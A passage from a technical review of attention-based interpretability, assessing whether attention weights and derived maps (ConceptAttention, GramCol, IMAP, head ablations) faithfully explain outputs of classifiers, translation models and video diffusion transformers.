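The last test partly supported the critics. On all four datasets, Wiegreffe and Pinter found adversarial models that predicted about as well as the original but whose attention weights differed from the original's by at least 0.4, on a scale with a maximum of about 0.69. But for a given change in prediction, these weights differed less from the original's than those Jain and Wallace had found, and on three of the datasets they worked poorly as guides for the simpler network. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention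 can provide plausible explanations, but that researchers should hesitate to treat it as the one faithful explanation.

Later work also questioned the correlations. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) reviews the objection that comparing two importance measures proves little unless one is known to be right, and that many such measures disagree with each other. The objection is fair, but it is weaker against Jain and Wallace, whose two comparison measures agreed reasonably well.

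### From labels to translations

Classifiers may have been a poor choice for testing whether attention explains outputs. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, ran similar tests on translation, where the output is a whole sentence. Shuffling the attention weights lowered the accuracy of text classifiers by 4.2 points on average, but it lowered an English–German translation model's score from 31.3 to 1.6 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations.

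They attribute the difference to the query. In the classifiers, the query is one fixed vector learned in training, so the attention layer works like a filter that lets some words through more than others. In translation, the query depends on what the model has written so far, and the layer has to find different source words at different moments. They also shuffled the attention in a translation transformer. The most damage came from shuffling the attention between source and output, which nearly cut the output off from the source, and from shuffling the attention in the output network's first layer.

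Wan's cross-attention has the same role as that connection, and its queries also change as the output takes shape. On this evidence, the finding that weights hardly matter should not carry over to video generators. The lemon cake that kept its shape when Hertz and colleagues copied its attention weights also supports this. But the translation result is about all the weights together. A model could depend heavily on its weights and still give a large one to a word that contributes little, such as "a" in the invented running-cat example.

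### The sign problem

A softmax never produces a negative number. An attention weight can therefore be large or small, but it can't show whether an input supported the result or worked against it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this misleads people. They took the input with the largest weight, removed it, and calculated

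ΔC = confidence with the input − confidence without it

where confidence means the probability the model gave to its original answer. If ΔC is negative, the model became more confident once the highlighted input was gone, so that input had been holding the answer back. Liu and colleagues call this a violation. They repeated the test after multiplying each weight by its gradient, which can be negative, and by only the size or only the sign of that gradient.

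| Violations, percent | Business reviews | News topics | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight alone | 31 | 28 | 40 |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 16 | 18 | 27 |
| Weight × size of gradient | 15 | 7 | 25 |
| Weight × gradient | 2 | 3 | 6 |

For questions about images, the brightest region worked against the answer in 40% of cases. Liu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the missing sign, but the third row suggests that this is only part of the cause. Multiplying by the size of the gradient still never gives a negative number, yet it removed at least as many violations as including the sign did. Probably many of the highlighted inputs had hardly any effect, so removing them could shift the confidence slightly either way. Multiplying the weights by the length of the vectors, as Kobayashi and colleagues proposed for BERT, can't give a negative number either, and it was among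 the worst methods in the tests by Liu and colleagues, together with the raw weights.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) shows the same weakness in a language model. The model was prompted not to use a certain word. In the cases where it was most inclined to use the word, the forbidden word received an average attention weight of 0.011 when the model used it anyway and 0.012 when the model avoided it. The average weight on "Do not" was 0.006 in both situations. These averages alone would not reveal whether the model had followed the instruction.

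### Do heatmaps help people?

A heatmap that isn't strictly faithful might still help people predict what a model will do. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (Akula and Zhu, 2022) tested this with 180 people who had no background in machine learning, divided at random into nine groups. Everyone saw pictures of birds and the label an image classifier had given each one. Five groups also saw heatmaps, each made with a different method. Three saw other kinds of explanation, such as a description of how the picture would have to change for the classifier to choose another bird, and the last group saw no explanation. Everyone then predicted which pictures the classifier would get right.

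The groups given heatmaps did not do significantly better than the group given no explanation. Two of the three other kinds of explanation helped. On a usefulness scale from 0 to 9, people rated the heatmaps between 1.5 and 2.1 and the other explanations between 6.1 and 7.4.

The title overstates what the study shows, because the classifier, VGG-16, has no attention layers of the kind discussed here. Akula and Zhu use "attention" for any heatmap of important regions, and they made theirs from gradients, altered images and other calculations. With about 20 people per group, they could also have missed a small benefit. Still, the result is a reason for caution about judging word maps by whether viewers like them or can read them, as in the pilot by Xiao and Legrady. Viewers mostly learn from a heatmap over a bird that the classifier relied on the bird, which they would have assumed anyway.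 A map of "cat" that lies over the cat may be no more informative.

### The debate returns for generative models

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, revived this argument, applying it to language models that generate text. Their earlier experiments had suggested that small words and punctuation help a model keep track of what came before, so they added a constant to the attention scores of these tokens, in every layer and head, before the softmax. The tokens' average weight rose by 16 to 24 percent. Two models did not improve, a third seemed to get slightly worse, and in the fourth, gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Dangal and Shakya conclude that such tokens matter because of what their vectors contain, and that average attention describes a computation but does not control it.

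The evidence for such a broad conclusion is thin. The largest model had about 3 billion parameters, and two of the four models had only two random seeds each. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the extra weight at a distance of 5 tokens but reported no effect at distances of 40 to 90 tokens. Raising the weights in all heads at once may also have helped in some heads and hurt in others.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) starts from this difference between heads and describes a method for finding which parts of a text influenced a language model's answer. The method removes random groups of tokens, measures how the answer changes, and uses the results to learn a coefficient for how much each head's attention weights should count. It can then estimate influence in new texts from the weights alone, about as well as methods that repeat the removals for each text. Plain averages over layers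 and heads were often quite inaccurate. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) extends the idea to a model that reasons about pictures, using the weights of every head in every layer to predict the effect of hiding a region.

These results suggest that attention weights contain information about influence, but averaging hides it. A typical word map is a plain average, so the criticism applies more to the map than to the weights behind it. Learning the coefficients for Wan would require many clips generated with words removed from their prompts, and a way to measure how much each clip changed.

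### What carries over to video

The objection about mixed vectors is stronger for video models with large text encoders. Jain and Wallace, like Serrano and Smith, found that attention was most informative when each vector stood for a single word, which is far from true in these models. If the vectors for "black" and "cat" overlap, attention could shift from one to the other without changing the clip much.

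The objection that other parts of the network matter grows stronger too. In the classifiers, everything the prediction depended on passed through one weighted average. In a transformer, each layer adds its result to the vector that a token already has:

new vector = old vector + attention output

Cross-attention adds its result to each video token's existing vector through a residual connection, and a small feed-forward network then adds a further result. The smaller Wan model has 30 layers, so it performs cross-attention 1,500 times over 50 denoising steps. Between these rounds, self-attention and the feed-forward networks keep changing the same video tokens. The attention weights add up to 1 even in a layer where the prompt adds almost nothing, so a map from that layer can look as bright as one from a layer where the prompt adds much more.

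For video, the sign problem turns into a problem of direction. A classifier's confidence can only go up or down. A value vector, by contrast, may push a video token towards fur and away from metal at the same time, so it makes sense to ask whether a word helped or hindered only after choosing a property to look at. Guidance adds a real minus sign. Many users replace the empty prompt with a negative prompt, a list of things they don't want to see. With a guidance scale of 4.5, the sampler then uses

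4.5 · (prediction with prompt) − 3.5 · (prediction with negative prompt)

A map for "blurry" from the second pass would be bright where the word influences a prediction that the sampler is moving away from.

The argument from alternative weights is much weaker for video models. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) restates it for transformers: different attention weights can lead to practically the same output, so the output does not reveal which weights produced it. In the film reviews, 179 weights fed into one number, whereas a single head of a video model might use ten weights, one per prompt token, to combine value vectors of 128 entries. Unless one token's value vector is a blend of the others, only one set of weights gives exactly the same output for that head. Other weights may still give nearly the same result, because value vectors can be similar and later layers can smooth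 out small differences. Cole and Grierson often saw little change in Wan's clips after distorting the map of a single word, as the critics would predict.

### What an equivalent test would need

Because almost any intervention changes a video, a test can't simply look for a change. Serrano and Smith foresaw this difficulty for tasks with many possible outputs, and wrote that such tests would need a new threshold. One way to get a threshold is to start with a single denoising step. A researcher would run the network three times on the same latent: with the original attention weights (prediction v), with altered weights (v′), and without the prompt (v₀). The ratio

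r = ‖v′ − v‖ / ‖v − v₀‖

compares the change caused by the new weights with the effect of the whole prompt. A value of 0.05 would mean that the new weights changed the prediction by a twentieth of what the prompt contributes. Dividing by the prompt's effect matters most in the late steps, where the Wan Team found that the predictions with and without the prompt become similar. Almost any change to the weights would look harmless there if a researcher measured only v′ − v.

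Small changes can add up over 50 steps, so the finished clips need to be compared too. Pixel differences would be a poor measure, since a cat that walks a little further to the left changes thousands of pixels. It would be better to check whether the same things appear, follow the same paths and look the same to people who don't know which clip is which. Whether two clips count as equivalent may depend on what someone cares about, such as whether there is a cat or how its fur looks.

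With such a measure, a researcher could repeat the search for alternative weights. Doing so clip by clip would invite the same reply that Wiegreffe and Pinter gave to Jain and Wallace. A fairer adversary would be a copy of the video model with retrained query and key matrices, which has to make the same predictions as the original for thousands of prompts while its word maps move elsewhere:

loss = ‖v′ − v‖² − λ · (distance between the word maps)

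where λ sets how much the second goal counts. If the copy produced the same cats while its map for "cat" lay on the grass, the usual map could not be necessary for producing a cat. If training failed to find such a copy, the maps would at least be hard to fake.

Removing weights would need a control too. Suppose a researcher sets the weights for "cat" to zero and the clip changes mainly where the map was bright. A simple outline of the cat would have predicted the same thing, because removing the word is likely to change the cat. The map adds something only if it predicts the location of the changes better than the outline does, for instance by also predicting that the cat's shadow will disappear.

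## The case for maps computed from attention outputs instead of raw weights

Some researchers accept that raw weights are a poor readout but think an attention layer's outputs, the weighted sums of value vectors, locate concepts well. A token with a large weight but almost no content, like "a" in the running-cat example, can't dominate such a sum.

### ConceptAttention

Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptAttention*, built their method for image generators that use joint attention, mainly Flux from Black Forest Labs. A user lists some concepts, such as "cat", "grass" and "sky", which need not occur in the prompt. The text encoder turns each into a vector, called a concept token, which then goes through the layers alongside the picture:

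1. The layer multiplies the concept token by the same query, key and value matrices that it applies to prompt tokens.
2. The concept token gathers information from the image tokens and from the other concept tokens. The image tokens gather nothing from it, so the picture comes out exactly as it would have without the concept tokens.
3. The layer's feed-forward network updates the concept token as if it were part of the prompt, and the result goes on to the next layer.
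4. In each layer, the method takes the output vector of the concept token and the output vector of each image token, and computes their dot product. A high value makes that part of the picture bright on the map.
5. The finished map is an average over the last 10 of 18 layers.

An invented example suggests how attention outputs can locate something that the weights miss. Suppose image tokens on a cat have the value vector (4, 0) and those on the grass have (0, 4). A token at the tip of the tail gives 90 percent of its weight to the rest of the cat, 10 percent to the grass and none to any word, so its output is (3.6, 0.4). A token in the grass gives 90 percent to the grass and 10 percent to the cat, so its output is (0.4, 3.6). The concept token for "cat" gathers 80 percent from the cat and 20 percent from the grass, which gives (3.2, 0.8). Its dot product is 11.84 with the tail and 4.16 with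 the grass. The tail is bright because it and the concept token gathered similar content, although the tail took nothing from the word. The map can therefore outline the cat well without showing what the word did.

Helbling and colleagues tested the maps on real photographs with hand-drawn outlines. They added noise to the photographs before running Flux. For photographs of one object, they supplied the object's name and a fixed set of background concepts, then counted every patch brighter than the map's average as part of the object. For photographs with several objects, they assigned each patch to the concept with the highest score. The table gives the mean intersection over union in percent.

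| Method | Image generator | One object, ImageNet-Segmentation | One object, PascalVOC | Several objects, PascalVOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAAM | Stable Diffusion 2 | 47.6 | 45.0 | – |
| DAAM | Stable Diffusion XL | 64.6 | 56.0 | 11.0 |
| Raw cross-attention | Flux | 59.9 | 54.8 | 27.0 |
| ConceptAttention | Flux | 71.0 | 76.5 | 51.4 |

DAAM, which adds up raw weights, ran on different image generators from ConceptAttention, so comparing their scores mixes the effect of the method with that of the model. The two Flux rows are a cleaner comparison because they share a model, and ConceptAttention leads there by 11 to 24 points.

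Part of that lead may come from the cut-off at the average. Mean average precision, a second measure in the same tests, needs no cut-off because it depends only on whether patches of the object rank above the others. On that measure, ConceptAttention beats raw attention in Flux by 90.5 to 87.2 on ImageNet-Segmentation and by only 90.2 to 89.1 on PascalVOC. The raw maps apparently rank the patches nearly correctly, but the average is a poor cut-off for them. Someone looking at a smooth heatmap with no cut-off might notice less difference than the table suggests.

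A further experiment, also scored on ImageNet-Segmentation, compared image tokens with concept tokens at different points in the layer. It also tested the effect of a final softmax across the listed concepts at each patch, which means that a higher score for one concept lowers the scores of the others.

| Vectors compared | Without softmax | With softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys (raw attention) | 49.9 | 59.9 |
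| Value vectors | 29.8 | 29.7 |
| Outputs | 65.0 | 71.0 |

Outputs do better than raw attention either way. The value vectors alone do worst, so the useful information appears only once the layer has combined them using the weights. The table also shows that "raw attention" here already uses the added concept tokens and the competition between them, so it differs slightly from the word map of the earlier sections, which records the weights the model gave to its actual prompt.

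The method depends heavily on the information the concept token takes from the image. When Helbling and colleagues stopped the token from attending to anything, the score fell from 71.0 to 35.7. Letting it attend only to other concept tokens did not help (34.9), but letting it attend only to the image brought the score to 62.0. The method therefore works mostly by comparing the image with a vector that the layers have filled with information from the same image.

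There is much less evidence for video. The lay summary of *ConceptAttention* says that the researchers designed the method for images and then found that it also worked on video generators, and the abstract calls the extension to video seamless, but neither gives a video score. One reader's online notes, also titled *ConceptAttention*, identify the video model as CogVideoX and mention that the maps were averages over frames. Such an average could show where a thing usually is, but not when it moves. The main source of measurements on video is the work of Jun and colleagues, who ran ConceptAttention as a competitor to their own method.

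### From one video token to a whole map

Jun and colleagues noticed that raw attention in video models often gives a blurred map with a well-placed peak. They tested the peak's accuracy on VSPW, a collection of videos in which people have outlined the objects in each frame. In each video they chose one object near the centre and one near the edge, and checked whether the map's brightest patch for the object's name lay inside its outline. It did about 95 percent of the time.

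This is a good result for raw attention, but a randomly placed point could easily land on a large object, and the paper reports no score for that baseline. The peak also comes from the scores before the softmax, so it doesn't depend on how much weight the other words received at that patch.

Their method, GramCol, keeps the peak and discards the rest of the raw map. In each frame and each head it picks the video token s whose query best matches the key of the concept c:

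s = the token p in the frame with the largest q_p · k_c

It then measures how similar every other video token's output h is to the output of that one token:

brightness at p = h_p · h_s

The name comes from the Gram matrix, the table of dot products between all pairs of video tokens. The method uses one column of this matrix. If s lies on a dog's ear, the map highlights tokens with outputs similar to the ear's, which usually cover the rest of the dog. The final map is an average over heads, layers and denoising steps. Because dot products depend on vector length, heads with longer output vectors have more weight in this average.

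Comparing video tokens with one another avoids a problem that Jun and colleagues found in ConceptAttention. In some heads of CogVideoX-5B, the dot product between the concept's output and the video's outputs was strongly negative where the concept appeared, so those heads darkened the region that other heads highlighted, though this had little effect on the averaged map. In GramCol, the chosen token always has a positive dot product with itself, and tokens similar to it tend to have a positive dot product with it too. GramCol also doesn't need a softmax across concepts, which forces "leg" and "walking" to divide a patch between them and weakens the maps for both "person" and "man" when both are listed.

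The choice of token matters a lot, even though the method discards most of the raw map. For motion words, choosing the token with the longest output vector instead of the one that best matches the word reduced the full method's score from 0.62 to 0.43. Choosing one token for the whole video instead of one per frame had the same effect. The map computed from attention outputs therefore still depends on raw attention for its starting point, and it fails if that starting point is on the wrong thing.

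For segmentation, Jun and colleagues used the 343 videos of the VSPW validation set, which covers 124 object classes. They gave each method a list of the concepts to segment and took the maps from a single denoising step. In CogVideoX-5B, raw cross-attention reached a mean intersection over union of 16.8, ConceptAttention 25.0 and GramCol 28.9. Using outputs again improved the maps, but ConceptAttention already achieved most of the gain. GramCol's labels were also less stable over time than ConceptAttention's, with a consistency over eight frames of 75.2 against 80.4, perhaps because GramCol selects a new token in every frame.

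All three are far behind systems built for the task. UniVS and DVIS++, which learned from labelled outlines, reach 59.8 and 63.8. VidSegDiff reaches 60.6 without such training, using features from the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1. However, its evaluation used the correct labels of the first frame to match segments to classes. The settings differ too much for a strict comparison, but VidSegDiff's score with an older image model suggests that the maps from CogVideoX are coarse at least partly because of how researchers read the features. The maps also start from a grid of 30 by 45 patches per frame, which limits how closely they can follow an edge. Enlarging them with a specialised tool raised GramCol's score only to 30.1.

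### Selecting heads for motion words

A map for "dog" only has to show where the dog is, but a map for "jumping" should also be bright while the dog jumps and dark while it stands still. Jun and colleagues therefore add two selections for motion words and call the result an Interpretable Motion-Attentive Map (IMAP).

Jun and colleagues first select which layers to use. An attention matrix can be treated as a random walk, in which a walker moves from one token to another with a probability equal to the attention weight. The largest eigenvalue of such a matrix is always 1. If the second largest, λ₂, is also close to 1, the walker tends to stay within one group of tokens for a long time, as expected if the patches of each object mostly attend to one another. Jun and colleagues average λ₂ over the heads of each layer and keep the layers above 0.7, which leaves 21 of the 42 layers in CogVideoX-5B.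 Maps from the 17 layers below 0.5 were much worse.

Within each of those layers they keep 5 of the 48 heads, the ones whose outputs differ most between frames. They measure this with the Calinski–Harabasz index, which statisticians use to judge how well data fall into clusters. Each frame counts as one cluster of output vectors:

index = [B / (F − 1)] / [W / (P − F)]

B measures how far the frames' average vectors lie from the overall average, with each frame weighted by its number of tokens. W measures how far the individual vectors lie from the average of their own frame. F is the number of frames in the latent (here 13), and P is the number of video tokens (here 17,550). The final map uses 105 of the model's 2,016 heads.

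This index uses neither the motion word nor any measure of movement, so a head whose outputs encoded only each frame's position in the clip would score highly even if nothing moved. In a sample of 1,500 maps from CogVideoX-2B, the index had a correlation of 0.60 with the quality of a head's motion map, so it does pick out useful heads. Running the same selection on clips of motionless scenes would help show how much of the index reflects movement.

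Separate evidence supports the idea that some heads deal with motion. *Controlling Motion Transfer in Diffusion Transformers via Attention Heads* (2026) used each head's attention between frames to estimate how every patch moved. Estimates from heads that mainly connect different frames matched the movement in a reference video more closely than estimates from heads that work within a frame. The experiment involved no motion words, so it supports the choice of heads but not the claim that their maps show the effect of the word "jumping".

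### How good are the motion scores?

No standard video dataset outlines a motion such as "jumping" only in the frames where it happens, so Jun and colleagues asked a language model, OpenAI's o3-pro, to grade the maps. They took 504 clips without camera movement, each 49 frames long, from MeViS, a dataset of real videos, and chose one motion word for each clip. For each clip, o3-pro received one image containing 12 frames, the 12 matching maps, and the maps laid over the frames. It graded the maps from 1 to 5 on five criteria: whether the bright area lay on the moving parts, appeared at the right times, fitted the word, stayed within the necessary region, and had clean edges. The scores below are averages of these grades for CogVideoX-5B, converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

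| Method | Without softmax over concepts | With softmax over concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Raw cross-attention | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| ConceptAttention | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| IMAP | 0.62 | 0.60 |

In the paper's main comparison, raw attention scores 0.36, ConceptAttention 0.45 and IMAP 0.62, but the comparison applies a softmax to ConceptAttention and not to raw attention. When both are treated the same way, their scores differ by 0.01 or 0.04, so moving from weights to outputs helps very little for motion words. GramCol scores 0.41 without a softmax or any selection, and the largest improvement comes from selecting layers and heads.

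The way that improvement arises is odd. Selecting only the layers raises GramCol from 0.41 to 0.46, and selecting only the heads raises it to 0.47, but selecting both raises it to 0.62. The number of heads matters just as strangely:

| Heads kept per layer | Motion score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.49 |
| 5 chosen at random | 0.44 |
| All 48 | 0.46 |

Jun and colleagues explain that too few heads leave out information and too many dilute it. That could make a middle number best, but it hardly accounts for such a narrow peak, which would require the fourth and fifth heads to add a great deal and the next five to cancel nearly all of it. The scores have no margins of error, so it is hard to know whether five heads would also be best on new clips. Users of other models should probably expect a smaller gain until someone repeats the experiment.

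People also seem to find IMAP's maps better, so the use of o3-pro as the grader is less of a concern, at least for the overall ranking. On 102 pairs of videos and maps, o3-pro's average grades had a correlation of 0.75 with those of five people. When the graders compared IMAP with ConceptAttention on 51 videos, people agreed with o3-pro on about 88 percent of the pairs, and IMAP won 89 percent.

For timing, however, the correlation was only 0.44, and timing is what should distinguish a map of motion from a map of the moving object. Some of the timing grades are also hard to believe. On CogVideoX-2B, ConceptAttention without a softmax scored 0.26 for placing the bright area on the moving parts but 0.56 for showing it at the right times. A map that mostly misses the moving parts seems unlikely to be that good at brightening when they move. On CogVideoX-5B, IMAP scored only 0.48 for timing,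 against 0.68 for location.

The published tables may also contain a mistake. ConceptAttention has identical values for HunyuanVideo and CogVideoX-2B on all five criteria and the average, and the conference supplement by Jun and colleagues repeats both rows unchanged. This looks more like a copying error than a coincidence, because the main table's row for raw attention on CogVideoX-2B matches the supplement's row for ConceptAttention in five of six values. It could still be a coincidence, since raw attention with a softmax also scored almost the same on the two models. The comparison between methods on those two models therefore deserves little weight. The rows for CogVideoX-5B show no such duplication.

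IMAP's advantage over raw attention is smaller on Wan 2.1. Wan has no joint attention into which a user could insert a concept token, so Jun and colleagues used the verbs in the captions. Both methods scored 0.43 on the 1.3-billion-parameter version, whose maps Cole and Grierson displayed. On the 14-billion-parameter version, raw attention again scored 0.43 and IMAP scored 0.51. Jun and colleagues take this as evidence that stronger models give better maps, though two sizes of one model are too few to show this convincingly. They could not apply IMAP to SANA-Video, which uses a large language model as its text encoder and puts a long instruction before the prompt, because they found no way to tell which of the resulting vectors belonged to which word.

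The ranking held on 225 clips with moving cameras, where raw attention scored 0.18, ConceptAttention 0.35 and IMAP 0.50. The evidence that IMAP produces better-looking motion maps is reasonable for CogVideoX-5B but weak for the small Wan model.

### Finding an object and explaining it

Even a map for "dog" that traced every dog perfectly would be plausible and would show that the model's features contain the dog's location, but not that the model used those features to make the frames. DAAM's match with hand-drawn outlines has the same limit.

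Helbling and colleagues used real photographs in their tests, and Jun and colleagues used real videos. Both groups added noise to the existing pictures, ran the model on the result and recorded the features. If somebody filmed a dog, some of its outline survives the noise, and a network trained to remove noise should be able to recognise it. A high score therefore shows that the model can match a word to something already in the picture. When the model generates a clip from pure noise, there is at first nothing to recognise, and an explanation of the prompt's effect would be most valuable at that stage.

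Real videos are useful for comparing methods of locating things because they come with object outlines and every method can be tested on the same clips. A generated clip might lack something the prompt asked for, which would make it unclear what a correct map should look like. But comparing methods on real videos doesn't test how generation works.

A more basic difficulty is that concept tokens can't have affected the picture, because no information passes from them to it. This is true even when the concept is also in the prompt, because the concept token is a separate copy. A user who generates "a dog on a beach" can ask for a map of "sky", which isn't in the prompt, and will probably get a good one. This is useful for finding things in a picture. But if a map for a word outside the prompt can look just as good as a map for a word in it, a good map isn't evidence that the word had an effect.

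GramCol uses the video tokens' attention outputs, which feed into the next layer, so its features are closer to the process that makes the frames. The map is still a comparison between patches. If two parts of a dog have similar outputs, they may have received the same information from the prompt, or from each other through attention between video tokens, or they may just look alike because both are brown fur. Jun and colleagues tested some cases where different things look alike and found that GramCol could separate a snowy mountain from a snowfield. This counts against the idea that it matches only texture, but it doesn't show how the distinction arose.

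The reported failures also support this case. In one generated clip, the requested motion never happened, yet the map still highlighted the object likely to perform it. In another, the person throwing a ball was outside the picture, and the map sometimes highlighted the fox that caught it. The maps may faithfully show where the model tried and failed to produce the motion, or they may only mark whatever usually goes with "throwing". Either explanation would account for the highlighted fox, so it can't show which is correct.

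Outlines are also a flawed target because a word can affect parts of the picture that don't belong to the thing it names. If "dog" also causes a shadow on the sand and a row of paw prints, a faithful map should be bright there as well, but a segmentation test would count those areas as errors. Researchers who tune their maps to raise this score may therefore make them less faithful without noticing.

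The maps are still useful for finding the dog in each frame or checking whether the features distinguish a dog from a fox. Helbling and colleagues show that image generators can be used for segmentation, which doesn't require the features to have caused anything. Good localisation can also suggest where to look for causes, since features that contain no information about the dog are unlikely to have determined where it appears.

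Jun and colleagues describe their experiment with random heads as a check on the faithfulness of their selection. Maps from five random heads per layer scored 0.44 and maps from the selected heads scored 0.62, so the selected heads do make better maps. But the experiment changes only which heads go into the map, while the model runs with all 2,016 heads in both cases. To learn whether the selected heads produce the motion, a researcher would have to switch them off while the model generates a clip and see whether the dog still jumps.

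## Whether the heads and maps that look meaningful cause the result

Li and colleagues ran a similar test on the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1, with a bouncing basketball instead of a jumping dog. They wanted to know which of the model's 360 cross-attention heads determine the ball's path, and whether these are the heads whose maps for "basketball" show it. They gave every head two scores, grouped the heads by those scores, and switched off one group at a time while the model generated the clip.

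### Scoring the heads

Li and colleagues use a score called convergence speed to describe how early a head's map settles on the ball's final path. They take that path from the averaged map of layer 27 at the last of 50 denoising steps. In each frame, they find the brightest spot, keep the bright patches connected to it, and draw a circle of the same area around their centre. They then calculate the share of a head's total weight for "basketball" that lies inside the circles at each step. Convergence speed is the average of this share over the first 10 steps.

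A head with a share of 0 for five steps and 0.4 for the next five scores 0.2, and so does a head that stays at 0.2 throughout and never converges. The score is therefore closer to measuring how much of a head's early attention lies on the path. It also compares one attention map with another, because Li and colleagues did not trace the ball in the finished picture.

Their other score, head contribution, estimates how much a head affects the model's prediction in the places where the ball ends up. It starts from the quantity

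L = Σ u(p) · d(p), summed over the video tokens p inside the circles

Here u(p) is the direction the network predicts for token p with the prompt, and d(p) is the difference between its predictions with and without the prompt. Li and colleagues compute d(p) from the intact model and keep it fixed. L is high if the prediction in the ball's region points strongly in the direction the prompt pushes it. To measure a head's contribution, they replace its output at every video token with its average output over the whole clip and calculate the change in L. This keeps the head's average output but removes its variation across positions and frames.

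Running the model again for each of the 360 heads would take a long time, so Li and colleagues estimate the change with attribution patching, a method from research on language models:

contribution ≈ (average output − actual output) · (gradient of L with respect to the head's output)

Multiplying the gradient by the full change assumes that L responds linearly. Under that assumption, one forward and one backward pass through the network give an estimate for every head. The estimate can be wrong where the response is nonlinear. Li and colleagues also generally keep only its absolute value, so a head that works against the prompt can score as high as one that supports it.

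The score leaves out any change at right angles to the prompt's effect on the prediction. Suppose that at a token inside the ball, the prompt changes the prediction by d = (0.2, 0). Averaging out one head changes the prediction by (−0.1, 0), and averaging out another changes it by (0, 0.5). The first changes L by −0.02 and the second doesn't change L at all, although its effect on the prediction is five times as large. The score also can't separate a push towards the ball's colour from a push towards its position. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no part of the predicted direction that represents motion alone.

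### Removing the heads

To switch off a head, Li and colleagues set its output to zero at all 50 steps. They sorted the heads by convergence speed and by their contribution at step 2, with the following results:

| Path in the head's map | Contribution | What happened without these heads |
|---|---|---|
| Not clear (speed below 0.1) | Below 0.5 | The ball no longer moved |
| Not clear | Below 0.5, but keeping layers 0 and 1 | Shape and path stayed the same |
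| Not clear | Above 0.5 | Shape and path stayed the same |
| Clear (speed above 0.1) | Above 1.0 | The path collapsed |
| Clear | Very low | The ball started in a slightly different place, but its path stayed the same |

The heads with a clear path and a high contribution are the best evidence in this experiment that a meaningful-looking map can belong to a head that matters. There are fewer of them than of the heads without a clear path, so the damage doesn't simply come from removing more of the network. However, the contribution cutoff was 1.0 for the heads with a path and only 0.5 for those without one. Removing any set of heads with that much combined contribution might ruin the path. Comparing two groups with the same total contribution, one with clear paths in its maps and one without, would help rule this out.

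Other heads trace the ball just as clearly but contribute little to the video. Li and colleagues suggest that the high-contribution heads add information about the motion to the video tokens, and that the paths in the other maps appear as a result. As with the earlier map for "cat", a high weight may mean only that the head is detecting something already there. Recording the maps of the low-contribution heads while the high-contribution heads are off would be an easy way to check this. If Li and colleagues are right, the original path should disappear from those maps as well.

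An ordinary word map averages over heads that produce the ball's path and heads that merely follow it. Someone who sees the path in the map can't tell which kind of head contributes most of the brightness.

Some heads in layers 0 and 1 seem to matter for the motion even though their maps don't show it. When Li and colleagues removed every head with no clear path and a low contribution, the ball stayed where it was. They suspected the first two layers, so they repeated the removal but kept the heads in those layers, and the ball fell and bounced as it had before any removal. Li and colleagues don't report removing these heads alone, so the model may depend on them only when the other heads are missing too.

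These early heads may score low because of how the contribution score is calculated. It compares a head's output with that head's own average, so a head that adds the same vector everywhere scores zero, even though setting its output to zero removes that vector. If the early heads mostly add general information about the clip, such as that it contains a falling ball, they would score low and still be necessary. In that case, replacing their outputs with their averages instead of zero should leave the ball moving, but nobody seems to have tried this.

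A high causal score can also mislead, because heads with no clear path but a contribution above 0.5 turned out not to matter for the motion. Removing them together with the low-contribution heads changed the ball's size somewhat but left its motion essentially the same. Li and colleagues conclude that these heads mainly affect static features such as the appearance of the ball and the background. That fits the definition of L, which counts any push in the prompt's direction. The score also describes one head at one step, while the removal affects a whole group at every step, so there are many points at which the remaining heads may or may not compensate for the loss.

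Li and colleagues sorted the heads using a single clip. They write that the findings also held in the great majority of other cases and seeds they tried, but they don't say how many they tried. Their appendix shows two repeats: the same basketball prompt with another seed, and a wooden cube sliding down a slope. In the second basketball clip, the ball moved in a physically impossible way even before they removed anything. All three clips show a single object against a white background, and Li and colleagues judged the results by eye. They don't say whether they sorted the heads again for each clip. If the same heads mattered for both the ball and the cube, this would suggest they handle motion in general.

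### Comparing with randomly chosen heads

*Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training* (Ha, Anik and colleagues, 2026) tested striking maps more formally. The researchers trained versions of Open-Sora, a video model that, like AnimateDiff, has separate attention layers connecting the same position across frames. During training, a small minority of heads developed distinctive maps. In one head, each of the 16 frames at first spread its attention evenly over all frames, but by the end of training it gave 76 percent of its attention to itself. In other heads, each frame attended mainly to its neighbours.

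Ha and colleagues chose their analysis in advance. They removed ten of these heads and compared the resulting clips with clips from the intact model and from one with randomly chosen heads removed. They measured warp error, which is how badly one frame matches the next after correcting for movement. Average warp error was between 0.025 and 0.029 in all three conditions, with no significant differences.

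The heads may still have an effect. Warp error rose closely with the amount of movement in a clip (rank correlation about 0.91), so an intervention that makes a clip more static looks like an improvement. Ha and colleagues conclude that their experiment neither establishes nor refutes a causal role, and add that it was too small to detect subtle effects. Li and colleagues could usefully add the random comparison to their own test, but it would help only with a measure that distinguishes broken movement from slow movement.

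A head can also look right by accident. *Training-free steering of video diffusion models for functional object interaction* (2026) describes a method that follows each head's attention from the first frame to later ones to find heads that track movement. Some of the top-scoring heads pointed the same way in every scene, so they would appear to track anything that moved in that direction. The method discards such heads before choosing ten to use. *Controlling Motion Transfer in Diffusion Transformers via Attention Heads* relies partly on diagonal stripes in the attention matrix to recognise heads that connect frames. Such stripes can arise when patches attend to the same place in other frames, as they do anyway in much of Wan's self-attention. Checking a head on scenes with different movements takes much less work than removing it, and would catch this mistake before anyone interprets the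 map.

### Replacing the weights

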